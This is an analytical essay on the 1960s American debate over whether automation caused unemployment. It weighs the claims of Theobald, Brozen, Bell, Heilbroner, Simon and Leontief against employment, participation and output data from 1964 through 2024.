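Keyserling agreed that demand was too weak but thought tax cuts were the wrong way to raise it. He called Kennedy's plan "a pigmy sent out to do a giant's job", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Toward Full Employment*, and objected that it relied on people in the upper brackets to reinvest their savings. He also thought the number of jobs created depended on what people bought. Extra spending creates fewer jobs in industries where productivity is rising fast, and demand for some goods is nearly satisfied even among people with plenty of money. He wanted the government to spend on slum clearance, schools, health and welfare. Bell found this convincing. Keyserling's proposal was close to the committee's transitional program, except that he expected it to produce full employment.

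Brozen blamed unemployment on minimum wages and union pay agreements. The federal minimum had risen from 40 cents an hour in 1949 (29% of average factory pay) to $1.25 in 1963 (51%). He argued that employers would not hire people whose work was worth less than the minimum, and that union agreements had the same effect in industries such as coal mining. In his view, more automation would help by making these workers productive enough to be worth their pay.

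But Brozen took the argument too far. He calculated that if wages had risen more slowly over the previous decade, the same technology would have supported 91 million jobs instead of 71 million. The labor force was only about 74 million, so some 17 million of those jobs would have had no one to fill them. The minimum wage also doesn't explain why unemployment rose among college graduates after 1957. It is a more plausible cause of unemployment among beginners, and Brozen used teenagers as his main example.

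### Teenage unemployment

The committee put the teenage unemployment rate at about 15% in 1964, and Brozen put it at 14% in May 1965, four times the adult rate. Theobald took such figures as a sign that ordinary jobs were disappearing for that generation. Bell's point about hiring gives this some support, since a firm that shrinks by not filling vacancies shuts out young people before it dismisses anyone. Silberman attributed the problem to the large number of teenagers, and Brozen attributed it to the minimum wage.

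Weak demand explains a good part of teenage unemployment. The Council found that when total unemployment rose by one point, the teenage rate usually rose by about two, because beginners have no seniority and are the first to be laid off. In 1957 total unemployment was 4.3% and the teenage rate was 10.8%. At the 5.6% total of 1962 and 1963, the expected teenage rate is about 13.4%, not far below the committee's figure. But by early 1965 the total had fallen to 4.8%, which implies a teenage rate of 11.8%. Brozen's figure was two points higher, so something besides weak demand was keeping teenagers out of work.

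Burns's data support both Silberman and Brozen. The number of teenagers working or looking for work was about the same in 1956 as in 1948, but then rose quickly. Burns also found that teenage unemployment rose relative to adult male unemployment in the six months after every postwar increase in the minimum wage. He estimated that raising the minimum by another 25 cents could add as much as eight percentage points to the unemployment rate for nonwhite teenagers. Four increases are not many to judge by, and two of them came when the number of young workers was also growing.

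The racial gap is a problem for Silberman, because the baby boom raised the number of white teenagers too. Among teenage boys, the nonwhite unemployment rate averaged 1.1 times the white rate in 1950–54, 1.6 times in 1955–59 and 1.7 times in 1960–64. Most of the increase came before 1960, when, according to the committee, cybernation first surged. Brozen could point to the 1956 rise in the minimum wage, and Burns mentioned the migration of unskilled workers from farms to cities. The Council blamed discrimination, which it thought had a greater effect when jobs were scarce and employers could be choosier.

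## Theobald's replies and the data after 1965

Theobald had made two of his three main defenses before Silberman and Bell published their articles in 1965. In 1963 and 1964 he argued that official figures hid much of the unemployment and that demand could never grow fast enough to cure it. He repeated the third defense, that abundance would eventually make jobs for all impossible, in May 1966, when he answered the economist Robert Heilbroner by name. No direct reply from Theobald to Silberman is known, but Ludwig and a writer in *Dissent* did answer Silberman. Theobald's next book, the edited collection *The Guaranteed Income*, described a future computer-run economy with fewer jobs, according to Kirkus Reviews.

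### People who had stopped looking for work

In August 1964 Theobald estimated that about 8 million Americans wanted jobs, more than twice the official unemployment count of 3.6 million. The official count includes only people who have recently looked for work. Nearly 4% of the labor force, or about 2.8 million people, wanted full-time work but could find only part-time jobs. Labor Secretary Wirtz had said that at least 350,000 young men had stopped looking. Adding these two groups brings the official total to about 6.8 million. Theobald gave no numbers for the remaining 1.2 million or so, who would have to include older people who had given up and underemployed workers in depressed farming and mining areas.

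His total of 8 million is plausible as a count of people who wanted more work than they had. But the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution used the same figure for people who were "not working", even though it included part-time workers.

Theobald's more important claim was that the number of dropouts kept growing. He thought their decision to leave was "largely irreversible", so the recent fall in unemployment reflected defeat and not new jobs. His evidence was a decline in the participation rate, the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work. If he was right, the rate should have kept falling after 1964 even when jobs were plentiful. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages, in percent:

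| Group | 1960 | 1964 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 16 and over | 59.4 | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| Teenagers (16–19) | 47.5 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| Women | 37.7 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Men 55–64 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 83.4 |
| Men 65 and over | 33.1 | 28.0 | 27.2 |
| White men | 83.4 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| Nonwhite men | 83.0 | 80.0 | 76.9 |

The overall labor force participation rate fell until 1964 but then rose past its 1960 level. The missing workers were also too few to support Theobald's estimate. The labor force of 1964 would have had about 900,000 more people at the 1960 rate, and about 1.6 million more at the 1956 rate of 60.0%, the highest of the 1950s.

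Teenagers provide the clearest evidence against Theobald's thesis. Many had probably given up on finding work by 1964, but they returned to the labor force when employers were hiring. Even with their return, the teenage unemployment rate fell from 16.2% in 1964 to 12.2% in 1969.

However, the overall rate does not show that women were joining the labor force while men were leaving it. Many of the men were retiring. From 1961, men could draw a reduced Social Security pension at 62, and Theobald had noted that an older worker who called himself retired could not take a job without affecting his benefits. Among men aged 25 to 54, participation fell only from 97% to about 96%.

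Theobald's argument holds up best for nonwhite men, most of whom were Black. Their unemployment rate halved, from 10.7% in 1960 to 5.3% in 1969, but their labor force participation rate fell by six percentage points, about twice the fall for white men. Counting all the men behind that drop as unemployed would raise the 1969 unemployment rate to about 12%. That is an upper limit, since some were students or pensioners, but the boom may have helped nonwhite men much less than the official rate suggests.

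### Output and unemployment from 1964 to 1969

The committee's $30 billion of extra output a year was only enough to hold unemployment steady. Bringing it down to an acceptable level would take another $40 billion to $60 billion, and the committee expected the task to become harder every year. Figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cover the next six years:

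| Year | Rise in output, current dollars | Growth after inflation | Unemployment | Rise in consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $47 billion | 5.8% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| 1965 | $58 billion | 6.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1966 | $71 billion | 6.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1967 | $47 billion | 2.7% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 1968 | $81 billion | 4.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 1969 | $77 billion | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Unemployment had averaged 5.7% in 1963, so it fell by almost two points in three years. In 1963 prices, output rose by about $128 billion between 1963 and 1966. Three years of growth at $30 billion a year account for $90 billion of this, which leaves about $38 billion, close to the bottom of the committee's range. The economy therefore grew by roughly as much as the committee had said it would need to, and Theobald's claim that no conceivable growth could stop unemployment from rising was wrong for the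 1960s.

Later productivity figures also weakened Theobald's case. Output per hour outside farming grew by about 2.5% a year from 1964 to 1969, so the fast growth of 1961 to 1963 looks like a recovery from recession rather than a lasting acceleration.

In Commentary, Seligman had compared using the tax cut against hard-core unemployment to lighting a match to Antarctica. He thought that even $30 billion of extra demand could do little for displaced miners, packinghouse workers and auto workers, because industries such as cars and steel were unlikely to expand enough to rehire them. He was wrong about cars. Bell reported in The New York Review of Books that by August 1965 jobs in Detroit had increased and unemployment there was below the national average. Factory employment nationally rose from about 16 million in 1964 to about 18.6 million in 1969. Seligman was more accurate about young people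 at the bottom of the labor market, since unemployment among nonwhite teenagers fell only from 27.2% to 24.0% over the same period.

The milder version of Theobald's premise, that full employment was possible only with inflation, fit this period much better. Prices rose faster in every year of the table. Wassily Leontief, a Harvard economist reviewing the automation commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, thought the demand economists had no answer to this. The government had asked unions and employers to keep wage increases to 3.2% a year, but many new contracts far exceeded that. He argued that without some limit on wages and prices, higher prices could use up the stimulus from a government deficit.

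By 1969 Theobald was describing scarce work as something still to come. The Ripon Society (1969), a group of liberal Republicans, summarized his view as a prediction that work might become so scarce that people would pay employers for it. It reported that there was currently a serious shortage of skilled workers, alongside too few jobs for people with neither much education nor a strong union. This describes structural unemployment and resembles Killingsworth's position more than Theobald's.

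### Whether full employment needed a war

The boom coincided with the Vietnam War, which gave Theobald's side its best objection. In a November 1965 letter to The New York Review of Books, Michael had asked whether the American economy could have full employment without a war, or even its present employment without the Cold War weapons industry. He doubted that civilian programs could fill the gap, because efficient programs on that scale would encourage cybernation.

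Unemployment was 5.4% when Johnson signed the tax cut in February 1964, and 4.4% when he announced a large increase in troops and draft calls in July 1965. Military spending fell in between, from $54.8 billion in fiscal year 1964 to $50.6 billion in 1965, so the war did not cause the first percentage point of the fall in unemployment. The tax cut did not cause all of it either, since the economy was already growing.

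The fall in unemployment from 4.4% to 3.5% is much harder to credit to peacetime policy. Military spending reached $81.9 billion in fiscal year 1968, and the armed forces grew by about 890,000 between mid-1965 and mid-1968. If all the additional servicemen had instead been unemployed civilians, the 1968 rate would have been about 4.7%, not 3.6%. The draft alone therefore can't explain the fall from 5.7% in 1963, but the draft and military orders together could explain why unemployment went below 4%. The tax cut alone would not have brought it that low, as Ackley had conceded, and the effect of further peacetime stimulus was never tested.

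Bell replied in The New York Review of Books that Western Europe and Japan had achieved full employment, and even had labor shortages. He added that the United States had kept full employment after 1945 while dismantling its wartime forces. The foreign examples are stronger evidence against Michael's argument, because purchases postponed during the war were holding up American demand in those years.

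Bell said that full employment was "no problem" for any modern government willing to use its fiscal powers, but events in the 1970s cast doubt on this. In 1975 American unemployment averaged 8.5% while prices rose by 9.1%. By the mid-1980s unemployment was about 10% across the European Community. Governments had learned that spending more could raise prices without restoring full employment.

Later American experience also counts against Michael. The committee had warned that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space budgets, which took 10% of output. By 2000 the military took about 3%, and unemployment averaged 4.0%. In 2019 unemployment was 3.7% and prices rose by 1.8%, so the milder premise about inflation does not hold as a general rule either.

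### The argument over abundance

Heilbroner was better able than most critics to see both sides. According to Akst's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), an essay for *The Wilson Quarterly*, he had warned in 1965 that machines were taking over office workers' sorting, filing and calculating skills and would gradually make human labor redundant. In March 1966 he reviewed Theobald together with Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation* for *The New York Review of Books*. He used the good employment figures against Theobald but thought Simon was too confident about the future.

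Heilbroner argued that even if most people could work as "psychiatrists, artists, or whatever", there was a limit to the total demand for things that people sell. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000 soon after 2000, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner extended this projection to $56,000 in 2025, $112,000 in 2045 and $224,000 a century ahead. He thought people would stop wanting more well before then, unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium". He did not object to a guaranteed income in the long run, but added that "the long run is still a long way off."

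Theobald (1966) replied that Heilbroner could not join both "the let's prepare and the wait-and-see schools of thought." He also teased Heilbroner for calling the guaranteed income a "Magic Rejuvenation Pill" in 1963 and then joining the "welcoming committee" of the Triple Revolution, although Heilbroner's name is not among the 26 on the printed letter to Johnson. Theobald predicted that children then in Head Start, the new federal preschool program, would go to college in a startlingly different economy.

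Heilbroner's position is consistent, since a policy can be right for 2066 and premature in 1966. Theobald's point about preparation has some force if a new system of income takes decades to build. But his letter gave no figures on jobs, and later data count against its one dated prediction, which concerned the time when the first Head Start children would reach college age. That was around 1980, when unemployment was high, at 7.1%, but 63.8% of adults were in the labor force, well above the rate in the 1960s.

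Simon replied in the same issue of The New York Review of Books that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determined the level of employment. He asked whether Heilbroner really expected trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average he projected for 1986, or $28,000 in 2006. Simon had "great respect" for people's ability to find reasonable uses for much more, given a little warning. He predicted that the world's economic problems for the next two generations would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance."

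Simon was right about spending but far too optimistic about incomes. He assumed that incomes would double every twenty years, which takes growth of about 3.5% a year. His projected average family income of $14,000 for 1986 was worth about $47,000 at that year's prices, but the Census Bureau put the actual average at about $35,000. His projection of $28,000 for 2006 was worth about $174,000 at that year's prices, but the actual average was about $77,000, or 44% of the projection.

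Theobald's own forecast of abundance was also too high. In 1964 he wrote that by the end of the century the economy could add $150 billion of output every year, and called his estimates "certainly conservative". In 1964 prices, output grew by about $100 billion a year in the best years of the late 1990s.

Incomes grew so slowly that Americans never reached the level at which Heilbroner expected a ceiling, so the data cannot rule one out. But people nearing satiation should have been saving more, and saving instead fell from about a tenth of after-tax income in 1966 to under 4% in 2006. Akst points out that midcentury writers had no idea how much Americans would come to spend on health care, higher education and pets. A third letter-writer in The New York Review of Books anticipated part of this in 1966, complaining that Heilbroner, Simon and Theobald all overlooked education as an industry.

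Leontief found a stronger argument for Theobald's long-run conclusion, one that does not depend on consumers' wants being satisfied. He asked readers to imagine a commission on automation for horses in 1907. The horse population had long been rising and would reach 20 million in 1910. Horses were working fewer hours and getting more oats, so the commission would have forecast that these trends would continue. Then cars, trucks and tractors became cheaper than horses at nearly everything horses did. People bought more transport and plowing than before, but no government deficit could have saved the horses' jobs.

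Comparative advantage does not guarantee the horses a living, because the wage at which they are still worth hiring may not pay for their oats. Leontief added that horses who owned stocks or land would have prospered. He therefore thought the main question was how national income would be divided between workers and owners. Unlike horses, people can vote, and he expected them to use politics to prevent such an outcome. The fable shows that technological unemployment on this scale is possible, but it is not evidence that computers were close to causing it in 1966.

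### The record since the 1970s

In his 1965 reply, Bell passed on a forecast from the automation commission's studies that any technology not yet introduced was unlikely to have a substantial impact on the economy before 1975, and that any still unknown was unlikely to be important before 1985. The first half held up well. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but productivity growth then slowed from about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 to about 1.5% between 1973 and 1995. If machines had been replacing workers as fast as Theobald expected, output per hour should have risen sharply. The second half is more doubtful, since microprocessors were in millions of personal computers by 1985. Even so, Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

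Factory work eventually shrank, though much later than Theobald expected. Manufacturing employment peaked at 19.6 million in 1979. Akst reports a loss of 6.3 million factory jobs, or 36%, between January 1990 and January 2010. About 12.8 million remained in 2024. Both trade and technology caused these losses, but other industries added far more jobs than factories lost, and total employment rose from 69 million in 1964 to 161 million in 2024.

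These figures also cover the generation that Theobald thought had little prospect of ordinary jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has followed a sample of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 since they were young. By age 56, they had held an average of 12.7 jobs each.

Men with little education did much worse than the totals suggest. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those without a high school diploma. Earnings fell partly because men who lost factory jobs often left the labor force for good. Among men aged 25 to 54, participation fell from 97% in 1960 to about 89% in 2024. Theobald described this kind of permanent withdrawal, but it took sixty years, and Akst attributes the loss of jobs to a mixture of trade and technology.

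Leontief's question about owners and workers has a similar answer. Labor's share of income in nonfarm business stayed near 64% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, including the whole period when Theobald expected machines to take over. It fell below 60% only after 2000.

The racial gap in unemployment has been more persistent. In 1969, after what was then the country's longest boom, the rate was 6.4% for nonwhite workers and 3.1% for white workers. In 2024 it was 6.0% for Black workers and 3.6% for white workers.
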